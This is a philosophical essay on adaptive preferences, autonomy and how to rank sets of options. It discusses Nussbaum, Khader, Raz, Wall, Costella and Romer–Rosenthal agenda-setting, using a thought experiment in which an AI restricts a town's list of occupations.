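Nussbaum still gives desire a supporting role, since she thinks it counts in favour of her list that people who gain one of these capabilities seldom want to lose it again. Vasanti, for example, now holds firm views about her bodily integrity. This argument resembles Elster's test of sending the labourer back to the farm. A sceptic could say that Vasanti has merely adapted again, to better conditions. But if people adapted equally well in both directions, those who lost a freedom would be as pleased as those who gained one.

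### Whose idea of a good life

Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others, whatever people think of them, and that the state may act on this. Liberals usually object that a government should not take sides on how people should live. Terlazzo (2014) applies the label to Nussbaum in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*. Nussbaum has reason to resist it because she presents her theory as a form of political liberalism.

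Nussbaum writes that some existing preferences "are actually bad bases for social policy", and acknowledges that her list of capabilities contains things many women have not wanted for themselves. She responds that governments should secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A woman may then choose not to vote, or to fast even though she has enough food. Nussbaum also hopes that people with very different religions and philosophies can endorse the list for political purposes, each for their own reasons.

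The reply works for a woman who has a capability and declines to use it, but less well for one who does not want the capability at all. To say that oppression has deformed this second woman's preference, Nussbaum has to judge what the woman wants, not only what the state should offer her. Nussbaum concedes part of this when she says that the notion of choice in her list is normative and does not match how many people actually reason.

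In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader accepts the perfectionism and tries to make it modest. On her definition, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions bad for that flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under good conditions. Khader leaves basic flourishing somewhat vague because she thinks people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the best life.

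This seems the better way to meet the objection, though it leaves many cases undecided. Hardly anyone disputes that hunger is bad, but if we limit the standard to claims that widely accepted, we can't use it to decide whether Mara is worse off for never having wanted to dive.

### Women who know what they are bargaining for

Uma Narayan objects to how Western writers picture women in other cultures. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she says they tend to imagine a woman who veils either as a prisoner, who submits because men force her to, or as a dupe, who accepts the rules without question. Her counterexample is the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, who belong to a Sufi Muslim community and live in seclusion. They complained that seclusion limited their movement and schooling, but they also valued the standing it gave them and knew that defying it would have serious consequences for them. Narayan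 describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy. They want some parts of the arrangement and dislike others, but cannot choose the parts separately.

She concludes that the standard for autonomy should be low. If a woman is an ordinary adult and nobody is coercing her outright, others should treat her choice as her own, even when her alternatives are poor. The state may give her better options but should not take away the one she has chosen.

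Calling a woman's preference adaptive can be insulting, and the insult can have practical effects, because an official who regards her as a dupe has a reason to stop listening to her. Khader shares this concern. Robeyns reports Khader's warning that people who try to identify adaptive preferences in practice may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off between different parts of a woman's well-being, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

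Khader answers the charge about agency by arguing that a preference can be adaptive without resulting from faulty reasoning. A woman who accepts a harmful custom to secure a marriage, and with it food and a home, may be making the best bargain she can. The custom still harms her flourishing and her situation is still unjust, but neither means that she is confused. Where a woman does have a low sense of what she is entitled to, Khader thinks it usually concerns particular goods. She may take it for granted that her brothers should go to school instead of her, yet fight hard over her wages.

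Khader therefore recommends that an aid worker who suspects people have adaptive preferences talk with them about how those preferences affect their lives and, if the suspicion holds up, work out a strategy for change with them. The aid worker may learn from the conversation that the suspicion was wrong. Ina Conradie, a development researcher, worked in a similar way with women in a South African township.

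Khader's answer avoids the insult, but it also leaves fewer cases in which anyone's wants have changed. If a Pirzada woman would choose schooling as soon as she could do so without losing her standing, her ranking of the possibilities has not changed, and only her options are at fault. Tagore's wife is harder to treat as a bargainer. Women who do not think neglect is unjust get nothing in exchange for putting up with it, and they do not know there is anything to bargain over. Narayan's low bar would give their choices valuable protection from interference, but it would leave an observer with little to say about what was wrong.

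### Disabled people's own reports

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and some say they would not want a cure. Non-disabled people often put this down to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this reasoning is circular. To call a preference adaptive in the relevant sense, one must already believe that what the person prefers is worse than the alternative, so one cannot then cite adaptation to explain away the evidence that disabled people live well.

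The reasoning would also discredit too many people. A gay man in a hostile society might have an easier life if he were straight and still be glad that he isn't. Few people now would dismiss his gladness as a coping mechanism. Barnes asks what justifies treating a deaf woman's gladness about being deaf differently.

Nussbaum's list seems vulnerable here, since it mentions bodily health and the use of the senses. Part of a reply is that the items are general and can take many forms. A deaf woman who talks with her friends in sign language has the capability for affiliation. A man who uses a wheelchair and cannot enter the town hall because it has steps lacks a capability, and by Nussbaum's standard the building has to change. This reply does not cover an impairment that rules out an item on the list whatever other people do. In such a case, Nussbaum's theory implies that the person lacks something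 central, even if he says otherwise.

Independent evidence would help decide when to believe him. Sen had some reason to doubt the widows apart from their circumstances, because hunger and early death are bad for people whatever they say in surveys. Nothing comparable shows that deafness is bad for the deaf. Deaf people also know things from experience that hearing people don't, particularly if they became deaf as adults and have lived both ways. Some people who became deaf as adults would go back if they could, like the colostomy patients Railton discusses, and others would not. Barnes seems right that neither answer should count for less merely because it comes from a disabled person.

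### Is adaptation the problem at all?

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that adaptive preferences are not a special moral category. Philosophers have used them as a reason to revise theories of well-being and justice, but in his view the fact that these preferences are adaptive does not explain what is wrong with them.

Suppose Jayamma accepts lower pay because she lacks other options, another woman at the kiln accepts it because of a head injury, and a third because a preacher persuaded her that women deserve less. If the problem is that low pay is bad for them, all three are equally badly off. If the problem is that their acceptance does not reflect what they really care about, that may be true of any of them. Neither explanation depends on the preference having come from a lack of options. Adaptation also does not make a preference troubling by itself,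 since nobody objects when people love fish because they grew up in fishing villages.

Dorsey's argument is persuasive as a point about moral theory. Sen and Nussbaum could accept most of it, because both ultimately object to the deprivation. But identifying adaptation can still be useful for diagnosis. A head injury affects one woman at random, while poverty and discrimination shift the preferences of millions of people in the same direction, so an official can predict whose satisfaction will be misleading. Robeyns suggests looking at class, caste and gender. Knowing the cause can also help in finding a remedy, because a preference that arose from a lack of options may change when the options improve. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, began to make demands after the programme reached them.

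### Growing up with a short, good list

Suppose Mara has a daughter, Lena. The AI has offered the town the same five occupations since before Lena was born, and Lena has never heard of any others. All five are safe, interesting and well paid. She eats well, goes to school, votes and has friends, and at eighteen she happily becomes a carpenter. Her preference is adaptive in the broad sense, because it depends on the AI's list. Whether anything is wrong with it depends partly on whether we hold a procedural or a substantive account.

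On a procedural account, such as Elster's or Colburn's, we judge a preference only by how it was formed. On a substantive account, such as Nussbaum's or Khader's, we also ask whether what the person prefers is good for her. The table varies Lena's upbringing and her trade independently to show how the two kinds of account differ. The bad trade is like Jayamma's, with heavy loads, unequal pay and no prospects. Colburn's verdicts are based on the narrower reading of covert influence, on which a preference passes if it does not depend on the influence staying hidden.

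| How Lena came to prefer her trade | Good trade | Bad trade |
|---|---|---|
| She grew up with the list | Colburn: no covert influence. Khader: not adaptive | Colburn: no covert influence. Khader: adaptive |
| Someone secretly conditioned her as an adult | Colburn: covert influence. Khader: not adaptive | Colburn: covert influence. Khader: adaptive |

Colburn's verdict depends only on the row, and Khader's only on the column. Each therefore misses a case that troubles most people. A procedural account has little to say against a girl's growing up content to carry bricks, if she would still give the same reasons for her choice after learning how it came about. A substantive account has little to say against secretly conditioning an adult, if the result is good for her. (Enoch's account differs from both, since he asks whether an injustice caused the preference.)

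It seems sensible to combine the two tests and treat a preference as suspect if it fails either, but Lena passes both because she has a good trade and had an ordinary childhood.

Perhaps she should pass. Every child grows up with a limited set of examples, and a village a century ago might have offered fewer than five trades, most of them worse. Whatever we decide about the list, her love of carpentry deserves respect now. Breakey describes a woman, Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her, however wrongly her parents acted. Similarly, if the AI's critics get the list changed, they should add to it and keep carpentry on it.

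Yet by Nussbaum's own standard, Lena's case may be worse than it looks. Practical reason, one of the ten capabilities, means being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Lena can compare carpentry with nursing and baking, but she cannot ask whether she would rather do something nobody in her town has ever done, because she doesn't know such things exist. If practical reason requires being able to ask this, then her list is inadequate even though all five trades on it are good. Khader's thinner standard probably does not require it, since Lena's basic flourishing is secure.

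## How many options, and which, autonomy requires

All five of Lena's trades are good, so anyone who still objects to her list must think that good options can be too few or too much alike. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known view of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks of an autonomous person as part author of her life. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that, on this view, what her life might have been and how it came to be as it is matter as well as how it goes. Raz distinguishes the capacity to lead such a life from actually leading one, and values the capacity only because using it is valuable.

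### Raz's three conditions

On Raz's account, a person has the capacity for autonomy if she has suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The mental abilities are modest, in that she must be able to reason, make plans and know herself to some extent. Raz says much more about the range of options, and he uses two imaginary people to show when that range is inadequate.

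Raz describes two people who make choices but are not autonomous. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there, with enough food and water. He can decide whether to eat now or later, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a predator that never stops hunting her, so she can think of nothing except staying alive. His choices are all trivial, while hers are all momentous but dictated by the need to survive. Raz concludes that autonomy requires some choices with lasting effects across a whole life, such as a choice of career, as well as small ones, such as when to comb one's hair.

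The options must also be varied. Human beings have innate drives to move about, use their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. An adequate range lets a person exercise all these capacities over her life, or decline to develop some of them. Five dissimilar trades might serve her autonomy better than two hundred clerical jobs. A range is also inadequate if every option but one would probably prevent her from continuing the life she already has. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist lacks adequate options, even though he could still live well without the piano.

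Mara probably passes the test. Carpentry, nursing and translation exercise quite different capacities, she has many choices outside work, and none of the five trades threatens the life she has. Lena passes for the same reasons. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall is not convinced that passing shows much. He thinks the Old Order Amish community does not offer its members an adequate range of options, even though they have plenty of chances to move around, love people and occupy their minds. He allows that a longer list of drives might fix the test, but doubts that anyone can complete the list so that it gives plausible results.

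Independence is a better ground for complaint. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz's remark that autonomy "is in part a social ideal", since independence is one of the proper relations between people. Burra reports a consequence of this. Two people may face identical choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because somebody deliberately interfered, and only the deliberate interference always invades autonomy. If a landslide had destroyed the schools for the other 195 occupations, Mara would have the same five trades and nobody would have invaded anything. (Critics of domination, which is subjection to another's unchecked power, go further and object even when nobody interferes.)

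### Whether bad options count

A person can live autonomously but badly, and Raz holds that her autonomy then adds nothing to the value of her life: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." He concludes that the only options autonomy requires are morally acceptable ones. Burra shows how this helps Raz explain why some freedoms matter more than others. For example, cruelty to animals is immoral, so the freedom to be cruel to them contributes nothing of value.

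If only worthwhile options add to the value of autonomy, a benevolent designer can delete the bad ones and claim that nobody has lost any autonomy worth having. Penner reads Raz as agreeing that a state may remove some bad options without lessening the value of autonomy, as long as doing so does not infringe basic liberties.

However, in *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of his book, Raz accepts Mill's principle that the law may use coercion only to prevent harm. He wants governments to support good options and the conditions for choosing among them. According to Robert George's article *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, Raz would have the law discourage victimless immoralities without making them crimes. A government could therefore fund courses in nursing but not in cheating at cards. But when an AI controls every training place and withholds one kind, Mara can't get that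 training elsewhere, so the effect on her is close to a ban.

Diving is also not a bad option in Raz's sense. It is dangerous, but it is skilled and useful work that wrongs nobody, so the claim about bad options does not excuse its removal. Within Raz's account of options, only the idea that Mara has enough options without diving could excuse it. Burra adds that Raz accepts many paternalistic restrictions when they are needed to promote a person's autonomy, and the AI could argue that a diver who dies at thirty makes no further choices. That argument is strong if diving is usually fatal and weak if it is about as risky as other hard outdoor work.

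### Enough options, or the best set

Wall shares much of Raz's outlook. He assumes that autonomy is one ingredient of a good life, whether or not the person wants it. But he thinks we should ask which set of options is best for someone's autonomy, instead of which sets are good enough. Suppose Henry has an adequate range of options, and we could add one more that would interest him without tempting or confusing him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to add it. The burden on other people may defeat that reason, but Henry's already having enough options does not.

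On this view, the AI cannot excuse withholding diving from Mara by pointing to the 199 occupations she still has. If diving would engage her, withholding it makes her set of options worse, and the AI needs a justification strong enough to outweigh that loss.

The largest set of options is not always the best. People who marry give up some future options, and being able to do so is one way they direct their lives, so nobody should guarantee them the largest possible set at every moment. Some options also entice people into things they would rather not do, as the sirens would have enticed Ulysses. Wall treats enticement carefully, because people also have an interest in meeting new ways of living that might change their plans. A designer who removed everything that might tempt Mara away from carpentry would protect her present plans but reduce her ability to revise them.

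Wall gives two reasons why a person needs a set of options even if a benevolent designer could choose for her. The first is that often no best option exists. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, he assumes that many good lives realise different values that nobody can rank on one scale, so a person makes her life her own partly by choosing among them. The second is that she needs control over her life. If someone always receives what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but never does any choosing, her life may suit her perfectly, but Wall thinks it lacks something because she cannot shape it. He also imagines a person who deliberates over several options and picks the one that, unknown to him, was the only one available. When he finds out, he judges that his choice lacked something significant, because nothing else could have happened even if he had decided differently.

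### Options that a particular person needs

Wall judges the quality of a set of options by how well it serves the person's own outlook and how worthwhile the options really are. Even excellent options do not contribute to her autonomy if none of them engages her.

The right set therefore varies from person to person. Many liberals think that autonomy requires choice in key areas such as politics, intimate relationships, speech, associations and work. Wall replies with the example of a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the market drives such farms out of business, he may have dozens of jobs to choose from but be unable to go on leading the life he chose. Wall calls the options someone needs to live the life she has chosen "vital options". A town that offers everybody the same five trades could suit Mara but be a disaster for a neighbour who has been diving for twenty years.

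Wall concludes that a modern society may be unable to give every member a range of options adequate for autonomy, because preserving old ways of life conflicts with making room for new ones. He distinguishes an interest in an option from a claim to it. The farmer has an interest in keeping his farm, but others may not owe him the subsidies that would save it. If they refuse to pay, Wall thinks they should admit that they have put something else ahead of his autonomy, rather than tell themselves that he has every option he could reasonably demand.

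The idea of a vital option is very useful for judging how much a deletion harms someone who has already made plans, but much less useful for judging a list that shaped the plans. If the AI withdraws diving from an experienced diver, it takes away a vital option. Lena, from whom it has withheld diving since birth, never comes to see diving as vital, so on this part of Wall's account she loses nothing. An adult's long attachment to an option should count in its favour, but Lena's lack of attachment to an option should not count against restoring it. Wall can still object that her list lacks worthwhile trades that would have engaged her, though that requires judging what she would have cared about with a longer list.

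### Good lives with bad options in them

Wall partly accepts Raz's claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good. A man who spends his days splitting pebbles on a beach gains nothing of objective worth from it, so he loses nothing of objective worth if somebody removes the opportunity. But having the opportunity and declining it may do him some good. When a person deliberately passes over a worthless option for a worthwhile one, she decides what not to do as well as what to do, and Wall thinks this plausibly adds to her autonomy. The addition is probably small. People usually have plenty of chances to choose badly without anyone arranging them, and Wall does not think further worthless options improve a set already rich in good ones.

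Wall's more important case is Paul Gauguin, as told by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and he cannot justify it to them even if he produces masterpieces. Wall nevertheless thinks that the opportunity to leave serves Gauguin's autonomy and could make his life go better for him. Raz's principle ties the value of autonomy to the pursuit of good things, and Gauguin pursues a good thing in a bad way. Nobody has a claim to an option to wrong others, so a designer might be right to remove it, but Gauguin would still lose something as a result.

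A defender of Raz could reply that the valuable option was painting, and that abandoning the family was only a regrettable means to it. That reply works if Gauguin could have painted equally well at home. In Williams's telling he could not, so removing the option to abandon his family would also have removed the art. Few of the options that a well-meaning designer would want to delete are as worthless as splitting pebbles. Boxing, gambling and deep-sea diving attract people because they offer something worth having. Wall's argument seems right to me for options like these, and it defeats the claim that deletion involves no loss.

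Enoch similarly concludes in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good and that bad options make no difference to its value. He thinks Raz's political arguments would need revising as a result. He also argues that relations between people are even more central to Raz's account of autonomy than others have appreciated.

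Wall, by contrast, gives these relations limited weight in judging a set of options. He accepts that a wrongful restriction is worse than a natural obstacle that closes the same options, because it also casts a shadow over those that remain. He thinks the difference is large when a spouse or an employer imposes the restriction, small when a stranger does, and vanishingly small when the government of a large modern state does. On this view, it would matter a great deal whether the AI is a remote allocator of training places or something Mara deals with every day.

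### Counting the options

Raz and Wall rely on judgement to compare sets of options. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have looked for exact rules. According to *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella 2023), this literature began with a 1990 paper by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. They tried to rank the non-empty subsets of a finite collection of alternatives. *A* ≿ *B* means "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*", *A* ≻ *B* means "*A* offers more", and *A* ~ *B* means a tie. Pattanaik and Xu required the ranking to be transitive and to satisfy three axioms.

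| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between no-choice situations | {*x*} ~ {*y*} for all *x*, *y* | All sets with a single option offer the same freedom |
| Strict monotonicity | {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* ≠ *y* | Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone |
| Independence | If *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≿ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*x*} ≿ *B* ∪ {*x*} | Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare |

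Each axiom seems harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which *A* ≿ *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options as *B*.

The proof starts with the first axiom, which gives {nurse} ~ {baker}. Add carpenter to both, and the third axiom preserves the tie, so {carpenter, nurse} ~ {carpenter, baker}. The same reasoning applies whenever two lists differ in one member. We can turn any list into any other of the same length by swapping one member at a time, so all lists of the same length tie. By the second axiom, {carpenter, nurse} ≻ {carpenter}. Adding the same further members to both keeps the longer list ahead, so every longer list ranks above every shorter one.

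A major advantage of counting options is that nothing Mara comes to want can affect the count. A designer who cuts her list from two hundred to five has removed 195 options, however happy she is afterwards. But a designer can also easily inflate the count. The AI could double the length of Mara's list by offering each trade once with a blue uniform and once with a red one. By the third axiom, a red uniform adds as much to a list that already has the blue one as it would to any other list of the same length. The first axiom has a similar problem, since it treats being able only to split pebbles as equal to being able only to nurse.

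### Valuing a set by its best member

Amartya Sen developed the view that a person's freedom depends on the value of her options as well as their number. The simplest way to account for value is a rule from ordinary economics that treats a set of options as being as valuable as its best member. If *u*(*x*) is the value of option *x* to the chooser, the value of a set *A* is the highest *u*(*x*) among its members.

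Suppose that instead of the five trades, Mara can choose only between diving, which she values at 10, and teaching, which she values at 6. The AI then removes diving, and in time she adapts and values it at only 3.

| When we ask her | Diving | Teaching | Best of both | Best without diving | Cost of removing diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she adapts | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After she adapts | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

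The AI does the same thing in both rows, but she loses 4 by her earlier values and nothing by her later ones. If an official evaluates lists by the current wants of the people who live with them, a designer can make deleting an option look harmless by waiting for those wants to change.

Even without adaptation, the rule gives no weight to a person's ability to choose something else, which Wall cares about. Before she adapts, Mara values diving most, so by this rule she would lose nothing if teaching were removed. By the same reasoning, a designer who correctly guessed everybody's favourite could offer each person only that option and leave them as well off as if they had chosen it from two hundred. The rule may be tolerable as a measure of welfare, but it is a poor measure of freedom.

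### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps found a reason to value options that a person would not choose today, which is that she may want them later. In a paper of 1979 he considered people who rank sets now and pick from them later. He assumed that extra options never make a set worse. He also assumed that if adding some options to a set gains nothing, then adding them to a larger set that contains it gains nothing either. He proved that anyone with such a ranking behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each set by what she expects to get from it. With *p*(*s*) for the probability of taste *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) for the value of option *x* to someone with that taste, the value of a set is

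*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*), where the maximum is over the options *x* in *A*.

(Kreps's own formula has no separate probabilities, because a ranking of sets cannot show whether a person thinks a taste likely or expects to feel it strongly.)

Suppose Mara thinks she is equally likely to end up adventurous, valuing diving at 10 and teaching at 6, or cautious, valuing diving at 3 and teaching at 6. With both occupations available, her expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. With diving alone it is 6.5, and with teaching alone it is 6. Removing diving lowers her expected value by 2, even though she may never dive. An option that is not the best under any taste she might have, such as splitting pebbles, adds nothing to her expected value, so padding the list with such options no longer raises it.

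But Kreps uses the same possible tastes to value every set, and removing diving may itself make the adventurous taste less likely. If Mara later thinks there is one chance in ten that her old taste will come back, she will expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 from having both, and will put the loss from the deletion at 0.4. Once she is sure the taste won't come back, she will put the loss at zero. So it is most useful to calculate the value of flexibility before the list takes effect, using the tastes people might develop with the longer list.

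### Costella's repair

Annalisa Costella gives the same defect a precise form. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all medical education, and he adapts and comes to prefer farming. She applies a ranking by the economists Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu, which works by pooling two sets, picking out the "essential" options in the pool, and counting how many of them each set contains. If *E* picks out the essential options, then

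*A* ≿ *B* if and only if #[*E*(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *A*] ≥ #[*E*(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *B*].

Suppose the essential options are Bob's favourites. Before he adapts, only doctor is essential, so the old set scores one and the new set scores zero. After he adapts, only farmer is essential, so both sets score one and Bob counts as equally free with or without the ban.

The usual remedy is to replace a person's actual preferences with those it would be reasonable for her to have. Costella objects that people disagree about what is reasonable. The philosopher Constanze Binder avoids that disagreement by deriving the reasonable preferences from the person's own deeper values. But this requires knowing how the options rank by each of those values, which even the person herself may not know.

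Costella keeps the actual preferences and changes what makes an option essential. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she argues that one reason to value options is that rejecting them lets people express what they care about. Bob says something about himself by choosing medicine if he could have farmed. For an option to contribute in this way, it has to stand in the right relation to the person's favourite:

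- She must be able to compare the two. Bob can compare being a doctor with being a farmer, but not with being the number nine.
- She must not be indifferent between them. Someone who would toss a coin between an espresso and an americano expresses nothing by picking one.
- The option must not be worse in every respect that she cares about. Bob has no concern that favours being beaten to death over a fulfilling life, so rejecting the beating expresses nothing that choosing the life did not already express.

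These conditions handle the padded list, because if Mara is indifferent between a red uniform and a blue one, the second does not count as another option. They also support Wall's view of Gauguin, since leaving for Polynesia would be worse for his family and better for his art. Costella and Wall differ a little about worthless options. Wall thinks that rejecting one can add to a person's autonomy. Costella denies that it adds to self-expression, though she allows that it may add to freedom in some other way.

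Costella's solution to Bob's case depends on the third condition. She argues that on the main accounts of adaptation, including Elster's and Colburn's, a person's ranking of the options by each concern stays the same. Only the weights of the concerns change, or the way the person balances them. After adapting, Bob prefers farming overall, but medicine still ranks higher on some of his concerns. Both occupations are therefore essential before and after he adapts. The old set scores two and the new set one, so the ban makes him less free however he feels about it.

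For example, suppose Mara cares about excitement and security. She scores diving 12 for excitement and 2 for security, and teaching 6 for both. If excitement has a weight of 0.8 and security 0.2, diving comes to 10 and teaching to 6. If she adapts by lowering the weight of excitement to 0.1 and raising that of security to 0.9, diving comes to 3 and teaching stays at 6. Diving is still the better option for excitement, so it is still essential, and removing it would take away one of her two essential options. Under the rule that only the best option matters, removing diving would now count as no loss.

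This is an improvement for cases where adaptation shifts the weights, because it needs less information than Binder's method and doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are reasonable. But it doesn't measure the size of a loss. Removing either diving or teaching takes Mara from two essential options to one, even when diving was by far her favourite. This limitation comes from the counting rule Costella uses for illustration, and another rule could combine her conditions with a measure of how much each option matters.

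Her claim that adaptation doesn't change how options rank under each concern is less secure. Elster's fox still cares about sweetness, but that concern no longer favours the grapes. Likewise, if Mara comes to think diving dull and scores it 5 for excitement and 2 for security, it ranks below teaching on both, so it is no longer essential and removing it is again no loss. Costella reads Elster as holding that someone with adapted preferences would still choose the original option if it became available. But she defines a preference partly as a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available, so on that reading Bob's preference for medicine would never have changed.

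Costella accepts that her method fails when society has shaped a person's concerns, as with a woman from a conservative society who finds a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every way. She calls this "higher-order adaptation" and treats it as a separate problem for freedom rankings. The distinction is reasonable within her debate, which began with people like Bob who once preferred what they lost. But higher-order adaptation matters more for evaluating lists, since it includes many of the cases that worried Sen and Nussbaum.

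Lena's case is even harder for any ranking based on her preferences, because she has no view of diving at all. Counting her options would show that 195 trades are missing, but not which of them would offer a new way of life rather than just a new uniform. To decide which ones she has reason to miss, somebody would have to judge what is worth doing, as Raz does, or find out what people like her choose when they know about all two hundred.

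## How much the designer of a list decides

Suppose that Mara, unlike Lena, knows about all two hundred occupations and has a fixed ranking of them from first to last, so her wants cannot adapt to the list she sees. Nobody deceives or threatens her. Even so, a designer who picks the five occupations on her list can almost entirely decide which one she ends up in.

### Arranging a free choice

Suppose the designer knows how Mara ranks *n* options and must offer her exactly *k* of them, and that she takes the one she likes best. The designer can then bring about any of her top *n* − *k* + 1 options, and no others. The proof takes two lines:

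- To make her choose the option she ranks *r*-th, list it with *k* − 1 options she ranks lower. There are *n* − *r* of those, which is enough whenever *r* ≤ *n* − *k* + 1.
- Her favourite on any list of *k* options has at least *k* − 1 options below it, so she never ends up lower than rank *n* − *k* + 1.

A designer who picks five of two hundred occupations for Mara to choose from can get her to choose any except the four she ranks lowest. She could become a diver, if diving is her first choice, or enter the trade she ranks 196th. Either way, she would choose freely among the five and could truthfully say that she preferred her trade to everything else on offer.

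A longer list helps her less than one might expect. With a hundred occupations on it, the designer can still get her to choose any of her top 101, and the list would need at least 191 to guarantee her one of her top ten. If someone drew five occupations at random, her best option would rank between 33rd and 34th on average. Knowing a list's length is therefore of little use in predicting what a person will get from it unless we also know how the designer chose the options.

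The designer also needs to know very little about Mara. To steer her into carpentry, the designer only has to find four occupations she likes less, and most people could do that for a friend. Steering a whole town with one list is harder, because the four occupations Mara likes less may include her neighbour's favourite.

A right to add one option protects Mara much better than a longer list. Suppose she may add any occupation after seeing the five, and the designer must then make it available. She adds her first choice and takes it, so the designer can bring about only one outcome instead of 196.

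This works only if she knows of her first choice. If the best occupation she has heard of is the one she would rank 40th, the right guarantees her the 40th or something better, and the designer can still decide which of her top forty she enters. A designer who controls what she hears about can undo much of the protection. Restricting options and restricting information are also closely related in theory. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) show that each problem in a class where someone restricts another person's options has an equivalent problem where someone restricts another person's information. The payoffs differ between the paired problems, so it doesn't follow that a particular designer could get the same result either way.

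### What happens on refusal

Formal work on collective decisions long did not address who draws up the alternatives. Elster points out in *The Market and the Forum* that social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, takes the alternatives as given, so manipulation of the agenda cannot arise in it.

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (1978) considers referendums on public spending in which one body, the agenda setter, makes a single proposal that voters accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law fixes and the setter cannot change.

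Suppose there is one voter, and that spending can be anywhere from 0 to 100. The voter wants 50 and judges other levels by how far they are from 50. The setter wants 90, and refusal leaves 20. Since 20 is 30 points away from what the voter wants, the voter will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away. The setter offers 80 and the voter accepts. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.)

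| Spending if the voter refuses | Proposals the voter would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70, the fall-back |

When the result of a refusal lies between 10 and 50, each point that makes it worse for the voter gives the setter another point. The voter would gladly have voted for 50, but nobody proposes it. At 80 the voter is no better off than without a referendum, and the setter takes all the gain.

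Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Standard cost-benefit analysis implies that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how good the old one is. In their model, however, voters will approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

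They also proposed a test using school budgets in Oregon, where a district needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit grew by 6 per cent a year from a base that reflected the district's spending in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low base will spend more today, because their voters face a worse fall-back. If setters had no such power, a district's spending in 1916 should make no difference. In 1978 this was still a prediction, and the model was simple, with a setter who knows how everyone will vote and holds only one election. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to uncertain turnout and sequences of elections.

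The setter need not be selfish. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs better schools. They also found that voters can be better off if the setter may impose some spending without a vote. In the table, 80 passes when refusal leaves 20, but a setter who could impose 40 without a vote would end up with 60, which suits the voter better. The right to refuse is worth more to the voter in the second case because refusing leaves 40 instead of 20.

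To judge Mara's list, we need to know what happens if she turns down all five trades. If she can keep a decent job, the AI has to take her wishes into account and offer something better. If she would have no income, she would accept a trade from almost any list. The AI may also have more power than Romer and Rosenthal's setter, because it could control the fall-back as well as the list. In the example, a setter that could lower the fall-back to 10 would get the 90 it wants, with the voter's consent.

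### Power over alternatives

Political scientists had reached a similar view without using algebra. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about American party politics, where he thought much depended on which conflicts became public issues.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized how their colleagues measured power. Robert Dahl, for example, had studied who governed the city of New Haven by looking at who got their way in particular decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power when they confine public discussion to issues that are safe for them. They describe a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be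 alone, or think that a committee would bury his proposal. A record of the meeting's votes would show no conflict over the policy.

A researcher who used Dahl's method on Mara would find that she got her way every time, since she always receives her favourite of the five. Bachrach and Baratz's objection to this method is sound, but silence about the missing options may also mean that nobody minds. It helps to find out what people would choose from a longer list, such as the 196 possible outcomes. If Mara ranks her trade first of the 196, she has lost nothing so far through the designer's power, and if she ranks it 150th, she has lost a lot. This measure fails if the list has shaped her ranking. Shaping preferences is the form of power that Lukes later added to the two that Bachrach and Baratz had described.

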